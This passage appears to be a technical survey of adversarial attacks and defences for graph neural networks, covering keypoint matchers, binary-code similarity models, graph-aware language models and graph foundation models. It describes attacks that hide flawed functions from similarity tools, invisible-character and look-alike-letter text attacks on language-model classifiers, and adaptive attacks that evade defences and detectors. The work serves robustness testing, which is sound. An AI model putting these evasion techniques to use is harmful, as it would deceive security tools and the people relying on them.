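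Newer matchers are slightly more accurate on clean images. The OpenCodePapers leaderboard *graph matching on pascal voc* lists 84.1% for a variant of *GMTR* (2023), compared with 81.2% for ASAR-GM. GMTR crops an image patch around each keypoint and processes it with a transformer. Moving a keypoint would also move its patch, so a tester should repeat the locality attack on such a matcher instead of assuming that its accuracy advantage holds under attack.

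### Whether an attacker can move keypoints

People marked the keypoints in Pascal VOC by hand, so moving one directly would mean altering the annotations, which requires very different access from editing a photograph. In a system that detects its own keypoints, an attacker could try to move them by changing the image.

Research on keypoint detectors suggests that this is possible. *Body Shape Privacy in Images* (2019) used small image changes to remove body keypoints and create false ones, aiming to stop software from extracting people's body shapes. Concentrating the changes around a keypoint worked better than spreading them over the picture. Shoulders and heads were the hardest keypoints to remove, and wrists were the easiest to create. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) attacks the networks that find feature points for SLAM, which a robot uses to map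 its surroundings and track its own position.

But neither result shows that an attacker could move every keypoint by eight pixels within Ren and colleagues' pixel limit. The body-shape experiments compared attacks at a mean squared error of 0.015. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the typical change was about 0.12 per value, roughly four times 8/255. The combined attack has separate budgets for changing pixels and moving keypoints, while someone who controls only the image would have one budget for both. A realistic test would include the detector and let the keypoints move only as far as the image changes move them.

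### Graph Matching Networks for program code

Software analysts often need to know whether a compiled function matches a known function, such as one with a security flaw. They may not have the source code, and different compilers turn the same source into very different instructions. Many tools therefore compare control-flow graphs, in which each node is a block of instructions that run in sequence and each edge is a possible jump from one block to the next.

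*Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compares two designs for this task. The simpler one runs a GNN on each graph separately, merges the node representations into one vector per graph and measures how close the two vectors are. An analyst can compute the vectors for a large database in advance and search them quickly. The second design, the Graph Matching Network (GMN), compares the graphs during message passing. It returns one similarity score, not the table of node pairs that a keypoint matcher returns.

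In each round, every node $i$ of one graph pays attention to the nodes $j$ of the other:

$$a_{j \to i} = \frac{\exp\left(s(h_i, h_j)\right)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\left(s(h_i, h_{j'})\right)}, \qquad \mu_i = h_i - \sum_j a_{j \to i}\, h_j$$

The function $s$ measures how similar two representations are, and the weights $a_{j \to i}$ add up to 1. The vector $\mu_i$ is the difference between node $i$'s representation and a weighted average of those in the other graph, with the most similar nodes weighted most. The network updates node $i$ using its old representation, the messages from its neighbours and $\mu_i$.

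For example, suppose a node has the value 2, the other graph has two nodes with the values 2 and 0, and $s$ is minus the squared distance. The weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so $\mu_i$ is 0.04. If an attacker changes the matching node's value from 2 to 1, $\mu_i$ rises to 1.05. Later rounds can amplify the difference, which makes a GMN sensitive to subtle mismatches between two functions.

That sensitivity may also help an attacker. In a GMN, a new block enters the weighted average for every node of the other graph in the first round, whereas in an ordinary GNN it affects only nodes within a few links until the final readout. Comparing every node of one graph with every node of the other is also slow. Two functions with 50 blocks each require 2,500 comparisons per round, and the network has to repeat the whole computation for each new pair.

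### Attacks that preserve a program's behaviour

In *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023) require an altered function to behave exactly like the original. In an untargeted attack, the altered function should no longer resemble the original, for example to hide plagiarism. In a targeted attack, it should resemble a particular other function, such as a harmless one that a security tool treats as safe.

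Capozzi and colleagues attacked three systems. Gemini, which is unrelated to Google's model, runs a GNN over the control-flow graph and describes each block by eight hand-chosen features. GMN is Li and colleagues' graph matching network. SAFE reads a function as a sequence of instructions and doesn't use a graph. All three return a similarity score up to 1. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the score reached 0.8 and an untargeted one if it fell to 0.5. Truly similar pairs averaged 0.79 and dissimilar pairs 0.37.

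The attacks add instructions that never run. Most repeatedly query the system and keep whichever addition moves the score furthest. The table shows the highest success rate for each system over all attacks and settings. Each test used 500 functions or function pairs.

| | Gemini | GMN | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | 36.6% | 59.7% | 83.4% |
| Untargeted attack | 53.9% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
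| Average number of instructions added in successful untargeted attacks | 11.4 | 3.7 | 7.6 |

Adding fewer than four instructions to a function was usually enough to hide it from GMN, even though GMN uses a graph. An attacker could change less of Gemini's input, because its features are coarse and only five of the eight depend on the instructions in a block. On random pairs of functions, successful targeted query attacks closed at most about a quarter of the gap between Gemini's starting score and 1, compared with about three quarters for GMN. Most of the pairs on which these attacks succeeded against Gemini must therefore have had fairly high scores already. The 36.6% in the table comes from an attack that used Gemini's weights, and its successful attempts closed about half of the gap.

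Knowing a model's weights did not always help the attacker. Capozzi and colleagues adapted PGD to programs. Their attack searches over the numbers that represent code, but most combinations of numbers don't correspond to real code, so it has to round its result to the nearest real instructions. Rounding can remove much of the attack's effect, as it can when topology PGD rounds to whole edges. On random pairs, this gradient attack succeeded in at most 38.3% of targeted attempts against GMN and added about 350 instructions on average, while the query attack succeeded in 59.7% and added 28. On Gemini the gradient attack did slightly better, so a tester should try both.

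Capozzi and colleagues simulated the edits behind these results by changing the data that the models read from each function, without recompiling it. They did so after preliminary tests had given comparable scores for the two methods. The added code never runs, and the attacks do not disguise this, so a system that removed such code before comparing functions might resist these particular attacks.

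Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, tested a wider range of edits. They applied eight kinds of behaviour-preserving change to 620 programs, producing 9,565 variants, and evaluated six similarity models. Models that use control-flow graphs, including Gemini, were less affected by reordering the blocks of a function than BinShot, which doesn't use the graph. This is unsurprising, because moving a block in the file doesn't change which blocks it can jump to. However, the most effective attack for making different functions look alike had a 100% success rate and added 14.75 instructions on average.

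Uhm and colleagues also point out that a model's design limits the attack. Four of the six models read only a fixed amount of each function, such as 512 instructions for SAFE. To compare models with different limits fairly, the researchers define a "transformation budget", which caps the number of instructions or bytes an edit may add.

*Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) presents Kelpie, an attack that needs no access to the classifier, not even queries. It makes one function resemble another in its control flow and mix of instructions. A targeted attack counts as successful only if the classifier accepts the altered function as the chosen one and fails to recognise the original. Across eight classifiers, the success rate was almost always above 30%, and above 50% with untargeted successes included. In one case study, Kelpie made functions with known flaws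 pass as their repaired versions.

To fool modern classifiers reliably, Kelpie had to imitate the instructions as well as the shape of the control-flow graph, so these classifiers evidently use more than structure. Fine-tuning the classifiers on Kelpie's output reduced its success, but a significant share of targeted attacks still worked. Kelpie's success rates are lower than the best in Capozzi and colleagues' experiments, but its attacker gets no feedback and must meet two conditions at once.

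### What to limit and what must stay the same

The two kinds of attack need different limits.

| | Photographs | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Pixel values and keypoint positions | Instructions and blocks |
| What the test limits | The size of each change | The number of added instructions, if anything |
| Why the right answer should stay the same | A person would still pair the same keypoints | The program still does the same thing |
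| How to check | Show the altered images to people | Use edits designed to preserve behaviour, then run the program |

For photographs, the limit on the size of a change is a proxy for whether the change preserves meaning, and it works better for pixels than for keypoints. Ren and colleagues' limit allows two keypoints less than eight pixels apart to exchange places. The point labelled as a cat's left eye could then lie on its right eye, but the test would still count the original pairing as correct. It would therefore penalise a matcher for reasonably pairing the points by what the picture shows. This is a form of the over-robustness problem described by Gosch and colleagues. One remedy is to limit each keypoint's movement to a fraction of its distance from the nearest other keypoint.

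For programs, the right answer depends on behaviour, so an attacker may change a great deal of code without changing that answer. Behaviour is harder to check than the size of a change, because ordinary testing covers only some of the possible inputs and one wrong bit can make a program crash. Edits that preserve behaviour by design avoid most of this difficulty. A limit on the size of the change is still useful for showing how little effort an attack needs, but it should be relative to the function's length. Capozzi and colleagues included functions with as few as six instructions and allowed up to 60 additions in their query attacks, so a function could become eleven times as long, which is a drastic change even if it behaves as before.

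A tester should change the photograph or program, rebuild the graph and then measure the result, rather than simply run Nettack or topology PGD on the finished graph. Those attacks could add edges that no triangulation would produce or remove a jump that the program needs, and they would miss the feature changes that come with every edit to the object. Editing the extracted data can save time, provided the tester fully rebuilds a sample of cases to confirm the scores.

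Rebuilding an edited program sometimes fails, and the success rate should count each of these cases as a failed attack. One set of edits exceeded Uhm and colleagues' two-hour limit on 23 of the 620 programs. An attack that succeeded on the other 597 would have a success rate of 96.3%, or 100% if the 23 were left out.

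## Attacks on models that combine graphs with text

Many of the experiments so far represented each paper as a list of zeros and ones. In a text-attributed graph, each node keeps its text, such as an abstract, a product description or a user profile. Models for these graphs use a language model to process the text, and an attacker can try to mislead them by changing the text, the edges or both.

### Three kinds of target

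In the most common design, a language model turns each node's text into a vector, and a GNN combines the vectors along the edges. The attacker can write text, change edges or add nodes, but can't set the vectors directly. This limits the attacker, because much of node injection's power comes from choosing feature values freely.

Other systems ask a language model to classify a node. The input contains the node's text and its neighbourhood, which is either described in words or converted into graph tokens, vectors that the model processes like words. An attacker can change the node's text, its neighbours' texts and the edges that determine which neighbours are included.

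A graph foundation model maps graphs from many domains into one shared representation, so that it can classify nodes in a new graph without retraining. Depending on the model, an attacker may be able to change edges, features, node texts or the written descriptions of the classes, but not the shared representation itself. One for All (OFA) is both a graph foundation model and a GNN with language-model features, and researchers have attacked it as both.

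### GraphTextack

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, attack GNNs with language-model features by adding nodes before training. Their attacker has no weights and no surrogate, but can query a model for its class probabilities. The attack adds one node at a time:

1. Create a population of random candidates. Each candidate consists of a list of edges for the new node and a class. The number of edges comes from the graph's own degree distribution.
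2. Draw the new node's features from those of existing nodes in the chosen class, using the model's predictions where labels are missing.
3. Query the model with the candidate in place and compute a score.
4. Keep the best candidates and combine them in pairs, taking the first few edges from one parent, the rest from the other, and the class from either. Change some edges and classes at random.
5. After a set number of generations, add the best candidate to the graph and start on the next node.

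The score in step 3 is

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{|N_2|}\sum_{v \in N_2}\left|C_v - C'_v\right| + \beta \cdot \mathrm{PR}$$

where $N_2$ is the set of nodes within two links of the new node, and $C_v$ and $C'_v$ are the model's highest class probability for node $v$ before and after the injection. PR is the new node's PageRank, a measure of how central it is. The attacker can't observe the effect of retraining, so this score stands in for it.

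The score is only a rough measure of harm. If the model goes from 90% confidence in a node's correct class to 90% confidence in a wrong one, the first term doesn't change, while a rise in confidence in the correct class counts in the attacker's favour. The attack also doesn't write text. Taken literally, step 2 copies the features of a real node, and a check for duplicates might find the copies.

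The table shows OFA's accuracy after each attack. The injection attacks added 5% more nodes, and the text attacks altered every text.

| | No attack | Best text attack | PRBCD on edges | Best other injection attack | GraphTextack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Pubmed | 71.7% | 71.8% | 65.0% | 43.1% | 42.1% |
| WikiCS | 76.3% | 74.3% | 67.4% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
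| ogbn-arxiv | 75.4% | 72.1% | 72.4% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| ogbn-products | 83.5% | 75.5% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 69.1% |

GraphTextack did far more damage than attacks that change only text or only edges, but so did the other injection attacks. The best of them came within about one point of it at this budget and within about two at smaller budgets. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from adding nodes, and the experiments don't isolate the benefit of choosing text and edges together. A direct test would fix either the class or the edges and search only over the other, but the published ablation instead removes parts of the search and the score. Removing PageRank raised the attacked model's accuracy on WikiCS by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs.

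The 2025 preprint of *GRAPHTEXTACK* also gives a theoretical argument for joint attacks. It approximates the damage from an edge change of size $d_E$ and a feature change of size $d_X$ by

$$L_E\,d_E + L_X\,d_X + \gamma\,d_E\,d_X$$

and assumes that $\gamma$ is positive, which means that each change makes the other more harmful. The preprint concludes that a joint attack does more damage than a single one for any fixed total budget, but this doesn't follow. With $L_E = 2$, $L_X = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and a total budget of 1, spending everything on edges does damage of 2, while an even split does about 1.5. Splitting pays only if $\gamma$ times the budget exceeds the difference between $L_E$ and $L_X$, so testers have to find out by experiment.

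### Language models that take a graph as input

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) attacked two models that turn a graph into tokens. LLaGA arranges a node's neighbours in a template of fixed size. GraphPrompter encodes the neighbourhood with a GAT and supplies the node's text separately. Both leave the language model frozen and train a small network, the projector, to produce the tokens.

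The edge attacks changed 10% of the edges. The text attacks had a budget of 10% of the average text length and made changes that a reader can't see. One replaces letters with look-alikes, and the other inserts invisible control characters so that scrambled text displays normally. The table shows accuracy for attacks made after training.

| | LLaGA, Citeseer | GraphPrompter, Citeseer | LLaGA, Pubmed | GraphPrompter, Pubmed |
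|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Metattack on edges | 50% | 56% | 73% | 77% |
| Look-alike characters | 32% | 52% | 36% | 55% |
| Reordered characters | 20% | 27% | 28% | 42% |
| Edges and text together | 10% | 13% | 12% | 19% |

The text attacks were much stronger than Metattack, even though Olatunji and colleagues optimised them to spoil an English-to-French translation rather than to fool these models. The joint attack had a larger effect partly because it made more changes, combining the edge changes with both kinds of text change. Random guessing among Pubmed's three classes would score about 33%, so accuracies of 12% and 19% suggest that the models may often have failed to name a valid class.

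Metattack harmed LLaGA more when it altered the graph after training than before training, the reverse of its effect on a GCN. On Cora, it lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 89% to 44% when applied after training, but only to 79% when the projector was trained on the altered graph. Training on that graph probably lets the projector adjust to the altered neighbourhoods.

LLaGA's template creates a further weakness because it has room for, say, ten neighbours per node and fills empty positions with placeholders. An average Cora paper has about four neighbours, which leaves six positions free. An attacker can fill these positions with misleading content by linking the paper to unrelated nodes, without displacing any real neighbours. Linking to several highly connected nodes lowered accuracy to 30% on Cora and 24% on Citeseer, but only to 76% on Pubmed.

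A likely reason the attack is weaker on Pubmed is that edges matter much less there than on Cora, as Kipf and Welling's results showed. Olatunji and colleagues suggest instead that Pubmed's size weakens the attack, but this is doubtful because the template covers only a node's surroundings, and Pubmed's nodes have about as many free positions as Cora's.

Their defence, GaLGuard, uses GPT-4 Turbo to repair suspicious text, removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds GNNGuard's filtering. It raised LLaGA's accuracy on Cora under Metattack from 44% to at least 62%. But Metattack doesn't change the text, so this result provides little evidence of how well the repair step works.

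### Graph foundation models

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, attacked six public models after training. They counted a model as broken if an attack through its real inputs removed more than half of its correct predictions on at least one dataset, and three of the six models met this criterion.

| Model | What the attacker edits | Largest relative loss |
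|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 98% |
| ZeroG | Class descriptions | 69% |
| OFA | Class descriptions | 63% |
| AnyGraph | Edges | 47% |
| OpenGraph | Edges | 30% |
| GFT | No attack through real inputs | Not applicable |

GraphAny's result is the clearest, since changing about four feature values per node halved its accuracy. The attack on ZeroG and OFA requires access to the class descriptions, which is unusual because these normally come from whoever runs the model, not from its users. It swaps up to eight words in each description, and each swap shifts every node's score for that class. Kumar and Mishra also replaced OFA's trained decoder with a substitute and switched off two of ZeroG's components, so they did not test either complete system.

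The count of three broken models may also be too low, since OpenGraph would be a fourth by their criterion. When they computed edge changes on an ordinary GCN with topology PGD and applied those changes to OpenGraph, its accuracy on Pubmed fell by 63% with a 20% budget.

OpenGraph builds its tokens from a singular value decomposition of the adjacency matrix. To test how fragile these tokens are, Kumar and Mishra changed them directly, which no real attacker could do, and measured how large a change made accuracy collapse. A change 12% as large as the representation itself was enough for OpenGraph, compared with 48% to 70% for ordinary GNNs.

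The cause is that the tokens are large while the differences between classes are small. Suppose one class has the token (10, 0.5) and another has (10, −0.5). A shift of 0.5, only 5% of the token's length, reaches the boundary between them. If the first number were 1 instead of 10, the same shift would be 45% of the length. Simple classifiers trained on OpenGraph's tokens were just as fragile, so the weakness is in the tokenizer, not the transformer that processes its output. However, the weakness is hard to exploit by changing edges. An attack designed to do so changed a tenth of the edges but made only 15% of the correct predictions wrong.

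Hardening the shared representation failed against attackers who knew about the defence. On GraphAny, rescaling the representation cut the attack's success from 38% to 11%, but an attacker who included the rescaling in the gradient calculation brought it back to 39%. Averaging predictions over random noise made GFT more vulnerable, raising the attack's success from 49% to 68%, and to 72% when the attack was adapted to the defence. GFT replaces each node's vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and the noise itself pushed vectors to the wrong entry.

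Detection worked better on some models than on others. Kumar and Mishra fitted a statistical test to clean representations and flagged inputs whose representations fell far from them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test caught every attacked input on GraphAny and GFT. An attacker who tried to stay close to the clean data could partly evade the test on GraphAny, but the attack's success rate then fell from 37% to 12%. On ZeroG, the one text model in the comparison, the test caught just 8% of attacked inputs. ZeroG's representations vary in about 73 directions, compared with three to five for the other two, which leaves far more room for an attack to look normal. The GFT result is of limited practical use because that attack altered the model's internal vectors and has no known equivalent in real inputs.

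### Whether language-model features make a model more robust

Good text features should help against false edges, because the better the features, the less a model depends on its edges. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025), a review, takes this explanation from an early benchmark, *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models(LLMs)* (2024). The review adds that accuracy still falls considerably when an attacker changes a large share of the edges.

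The broadest evidence that language models make GNNs more robust to poisoning comes from *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026). They combined eight ways of producing features with three GNNs and poisoned the 24 resulting models with six edge attacks and three text attacks. The models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than a baseline with simpler word features. The language models may have seen Cora's papers, and perhaps their classes, during pretraining, which could have inflated their robustness. Ma, Wang and Yan therefore included a set of papers released after many of the language models, and found no systematic link between such leakage and robustness.

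*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) gives evidence on both sides. It introduces BadGraph, an attack that changes text and edges together. The table shows GraphSAGE's accuracy on Cora with features from TF-IDF (a weighted word count) or SBERT (a language model that encodes sentences).

| Attack | TF-IDF | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| PGD on edges | 77.4% | 79.5% |
| BadGraph, text only | 73.9% | 64.3% |
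| BadGraph, edges only | 76.4% | 70.2% |
| BadGraph, both | 54.7% | 39.9% |

SBERT was slightly better under PGD and much worse under BadGraph. The SBERT model lost 46 points under the joint attack, compared with 22 and 16 under the separate attacks (38 in total), so text and edge changes did reinforce each other here. Kumar and Mishra found no such effect on the foundation models AnyGraph and ZeroG, where joint attacks were only as effective as the best single attack.

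*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of model types, tested 13 models on graphs they had not been trained on. The table shows the average relative loss of accuracy.

| Attack | GNN makes the prediction | Language model with the graph in words | Language model with graph tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed edges | 18.4% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| New nodes | 19.2% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
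| Rewritten text | 8.3% | 21.2% | 20.3% |

The pattern is plausible, but both halves are probably exaggerated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed the edge changes on a GCN, which makes them more effective against other GNNs. Some of the language models also had such low accuracy before the attack that it couldn't fall much further. LLaGA scored 14.8% on Cora without an attack, about the same as guessing among seven classes. Its apparent stability under edge changes in this study therefore doesn't contradict its collapse in Olatunji and colleagues' experiments, where it had trained on Cora and started at 89%.

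The text attack prompts a language model to rewrite a node's text so that the predicted class changes, while keeping the length and fluency similar. As described, it does not require the subject to stay the same. If the new abstract describes a paper from another class, the changed prediction is correct. This could also explain why models with newer language models lost over 22% of their accuracy on rewritten text, while one with the older Vicuna lost 16%. The newer language models may interpret the new text more accurately.

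Language-model features probably make a GNN more robust to ordinary edge attacks, but they don't make it robust to an attacker who can also write text. A model that uses a language model to make the prediction depends even more on the text being trustworthy.

### What a tester should add

An attack on features counts only if somebody could write the corresponding text. One way to ensure this is to do what WTGIA, the injection attack used in *ZeroGAR*, does: it optimises which words a new node should contain, then has a language model write a passage that includes them and avoids conflicting words. The tester should encode the finished passage and measure the attack's success on that encoding, since turning the words into a passage may have weakened the attack. People who don't know the intended class should read a sample of the passages and say which class each belongs to. Searching for look-alike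 letters and invisible characters is also worthwhile, because text that looks normal on screen may be gibberish to the model.

Testers should run text and edge attacks separately before combining them. A joint attack with two full budgets will usually do more damage than either attack alone, so that result doesn't show that combining them is efficient. A fairer comparison gives the joint attack half of each budget. If it still does more damage than either attack with its full budget, the two kinds of change reinforce each other, and a defence that checks only text or only edges will miss part of the danger.

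## Testing whether a defence works

Most defences deal with false edges, and researchers usually test a new one by attacking an ordinary GCN, giving the altered graph to the defended model and measuring how much accuracy the defence saves. The attacker in this test knows nothing about the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and looks for changes that get past it, and the defence often saves much less accuracy.

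### How the main defences work

The simplest defence deletes suspicious edges before the GNN uses the graph. Wu and colleagues noticed that attacks on Cora-ML tend to link a target to papers with which it has no words in common. They measure the overlap between papers $u$ and $v$ with the Jaccard score:

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of words that occur in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ are the numbers of words that occur in only one. If one paper has four words, the other has three and they share two, the score is 2/5. The Jaccard filter deletes every edge with a score of zero. This added less than eight seconds to training.

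Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 40 targets in Cora-ML. After Nettack, a GCN classified 2.5% of them correctly without the filter and 60% with it. After their own integrated-gradients attack, the figures were 0% and 75%. Accuracy on the clean graph was 80.9% without the filter and 80.7% with it, excluding runs that scored 75% or less. None of the attacks was adapted to the filter.

Low-rank cleaning rebuilds the adjacency matrix from its strongest patterns. A defence called SVD-GCN uses singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, and keeps only the $r$ largest:

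$$A \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top$$

The columns of $U_r$ and $V_r$ describe the patterns, and $\Sigma_r$ holds their sizes. Suppose a graph has two groups of ten nodes, and each node has edges only to itself and the rest of its group. Two patterns reproduce the adjacency matrix exactly. If an attacker adds one edge between the groups, the best approximation with two patterns gives the false edge a weight of only 0.19, while the weights of the genuine edges stay within 3% of 1.

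Robust aggregation changes how the GNN combines neighbours. In the averaging example, an injected neighbour of value −4 moved the node's score to −0.4, but the median of the same five values (1, 1, 1, −1 and −4) is still 1. Soft-Median-GDC, by Geisler and colleagues, uses a smooth version of the median that gives a neighbour less weight the further its representation lies from the neighbourhood's median. This limits how far one neighbour can pull the result, but not how many false neighbours an attacker can add. If the false neighbours have the ordinary value of −1, the median turns negative after three additions, just as the mean does.

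Adversarial training leaves the graph alone and changes the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{A' \in \mathcal{P}(A)} \; L\left(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\right)$$

The trainer attacks the current model, takes a training step on the altered graph and repeats, much as ASAR-GM does with photographs.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by type. They chose seven, usually the most cited of each type, before running any experiments. Then they designed attacks on each with full knowledge of the model, its weights and the defence.

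| Defence | What it does | How the attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | Nettack chooses only among edges that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns | Weights each edge by how much of it the cleaning preserves |
| ProGNN | Learns new edge weights that favour few edges, low rank and similar neighbours | Drops the low-rank term during the search and uses several models with different random starts |
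| GRAND | Trains on copies of the graph with some nodes' features deleted | Starts from a graph that fooled ProGNN and fixes the random seed |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar representations | Stops the similarity cutoff from blocking gradients |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to features with high estimated variance | Uses gradients directly, with one constant changed for stability |
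| Soft-Median-GDC | Gives less weight to neighbours far from the median | Computes distances to all nodes, so that every missing edge has a gradient |

The experiments covered evasion and poisoning on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each dataset. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks had 120 target nodes per split, each with 1 to 25 edges, and could change up to twice as many edges as the target had. The fixed attacks used for comparison were generated on an undefended GCN, using Nettack for single targets and, for global attacks, whichever of several methods hurt the GCN most. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tuned the defences and the GCN for robustness, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the results.

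They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, because below that level it would be better to ignore the edges. On average, the area was 40% smaller under the adaptive attacks than under the fixed ones, which is different from a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy.

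Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well as it did. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than their original papers reported. GRAND, for instance, did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora-ML. Under local attacks, most defences had little or no advantage. SVD-GCN did worst. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% in one global setting and 9% in the other.

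The defences failed in different ways. Adding edges to highly connected nodes was especially effective against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges worked unusually well against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested each model against the global attacks designed for the others. In 15 of 16 cases, the most effective attack on a model was the one designed for it.

The published collection of altered graphs is a quick first test. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs isn't robust in the worst case, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had lacked the graphs designed to attack it.

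These attackers know far more than most real ones would, so a defence that fails against them may still stop some outsiders. But this should not reassure users of the Jaccard filter much, because it took only about half an hour to break. An outsider who suspects a filter can choose false links to papers that share a word or two with the target.

### Adapting an attack to SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN took about three days to break. Nettack did badly against it because the cleaning step removed most of the edges Nettack added. Gradients were also of little use, because a tiny change to the adjacency matrix can greatly change the gradient of the decomposition.

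Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the cleaning step during the search. If $\delta A$ holds the attacker's changes and $\mathrm{LR}$ is the low-rank approximation, they used

$$\mathrm{LR}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LR}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $P$ is the projection onto the $r$ strongest patterns of the clean graph. $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change at node $i$ the cleaning preserves. The first term no longer depends on the attacker's changes, so the search needs no gradient through the decomposition.

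If a hub has 100 neighbours with no other edges, and two patterns are kept, $P_{ii}$ is 1 for the hub and 0.01 for each neighbour. An edge from the hub to a previously unconnected node therefore gets a weight of 0.5, while an edge between two of the hub's neighbours gets 0.01. The strongest patterns in the real graphs are also concentrated on a few nodes, and the attack learns to use them.

The same weights work for other searches, such as Nettack, where the attacker adds $\log W_{ij}$ to the score of each edge. The attacker uses the approximation only to find changes. The final test uses the real SVD-GCN with its cleaning step intact.

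The researchers who proposed SVD-GCN had also tried an adaptive attack on it. Their attack did less damage than the one by Mujkanovic and colleagues, even though it allowed fractional changes throughout the adjacency matrix and the later one did not. Readers therefore need to know how much effort went into an attack, as well as whether it was adaptive.

### How a model can remember the clean graph

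Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, partly because its reported gains seemed to come from other techniques. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), Gosch, Geisler and colleagues traced the problem to the data split.

In transductive classification, the test papers and their citations are already in the training graph. If the attack comes after training, the attacker's changes are the only new thing in the test. A defence could therefore store the clean graph and use it in place of the graph it receives. Its accuracy under attack would equal its clean accuracy, however large the attacker's budget. Gosch and colleagues prove that a model with the lowest possible clean error, combined with this substitution, is an optimal solution to transductive adversarial training. The defence is useless for a network that gains new papers or accounts, because the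 stored graph doesn't contain them.

A trained network can do something similar without storing the graph. Xu and colleagues, who introduced topology PGD, combined adversarial training with self-training, in which an ordinary model first predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and the final model then trains on those predictions too. Because the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, the final model learns what the first model predicted for them on the clean graph.

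Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately on Cora, using PGD with a 10% budget. Most of the GCN's gain came from self-training, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They then trained a more flexible model, GPRGNN, against an attacker with a budget equal to 100% of the edges. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had learned to ignore the edges and reproduce the predicted label that went with each paper's words. All eight earlier papers on adversarial training in their comparison used the transductive setting.

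The flaw affects tests of evasion but not of poisoning, where the model is never trained on the clean graph and so can't memorise it. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that adversarial training is a doubtful defence against poisoning, because it would teach the model to keep its predictions stable around a graph that the attacker has already altered.

### What adversarial training achieved on unseen nodes

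Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiments in an inductive setting, in which the test nodes join the graph only after training. GPRGNN computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H\right)$$

where $H$ is the output of a small network that reads each node's own features, and $\gamma_k$ is a trainable weight for information from $k$ steps away. A GCN has no such weights, so training can do less to change how it uses its neighbours.

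They also limited the attacker more tightly with LR-BCD, a version of PRBCD that caps the number of edges changed at each node at half the node's degree. It goes through the candidate flips from most to least valuable and skips any that would exceed a node's limit. Without such a limit, an attacker can replace a node's whole neighbourhood, and the model learns to ignore edges. On a small social network, GPRGNN almost ignored the edges when trained without local limits, but still used them when trained with limits.

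The table shows accuracy before and after LR-BCD changed 25% of the edges at the test nodes. WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia articles.

| | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, clean | GPRGNN, attacked | GPRGNN with adversarial training, clean | GPRGNN with adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 48.5% | 83.5% | 57.0% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 45.3% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
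| Pubmed | 77.4% | 52.8% | 78.8% | 54.0% | 80.5% | 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 74.6% | 35.4% | 72.8% | 49.7% | 73.3% | 62.8% |

These gains are large and come with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but they depend on the model. On Citeseer, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 19.3 points for GPRGNN and 10.9 points for a GCN. Soft-Median-GDC reached 61.5% in the same test.

The gains also depend on which changes the training attack can make. When the attacker had no local limits, a GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD scored 60.9% on Citeseer, compared with 64.3% for one trained with PRBCD.

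The attacks were adaptive, since they used the gradients of the defended models. But the table shows each trained model's accuracy against the kind of attack it was trained on, which is the test most favourable to it. EvA would be a useful second test, since it did much more damage than PRBCD to a GCN on unseen papers from Cora-ML. The defended models' true worst-case accuracy is probably lower than the table suggests, but it is impossible to tell by how much without running EvA.

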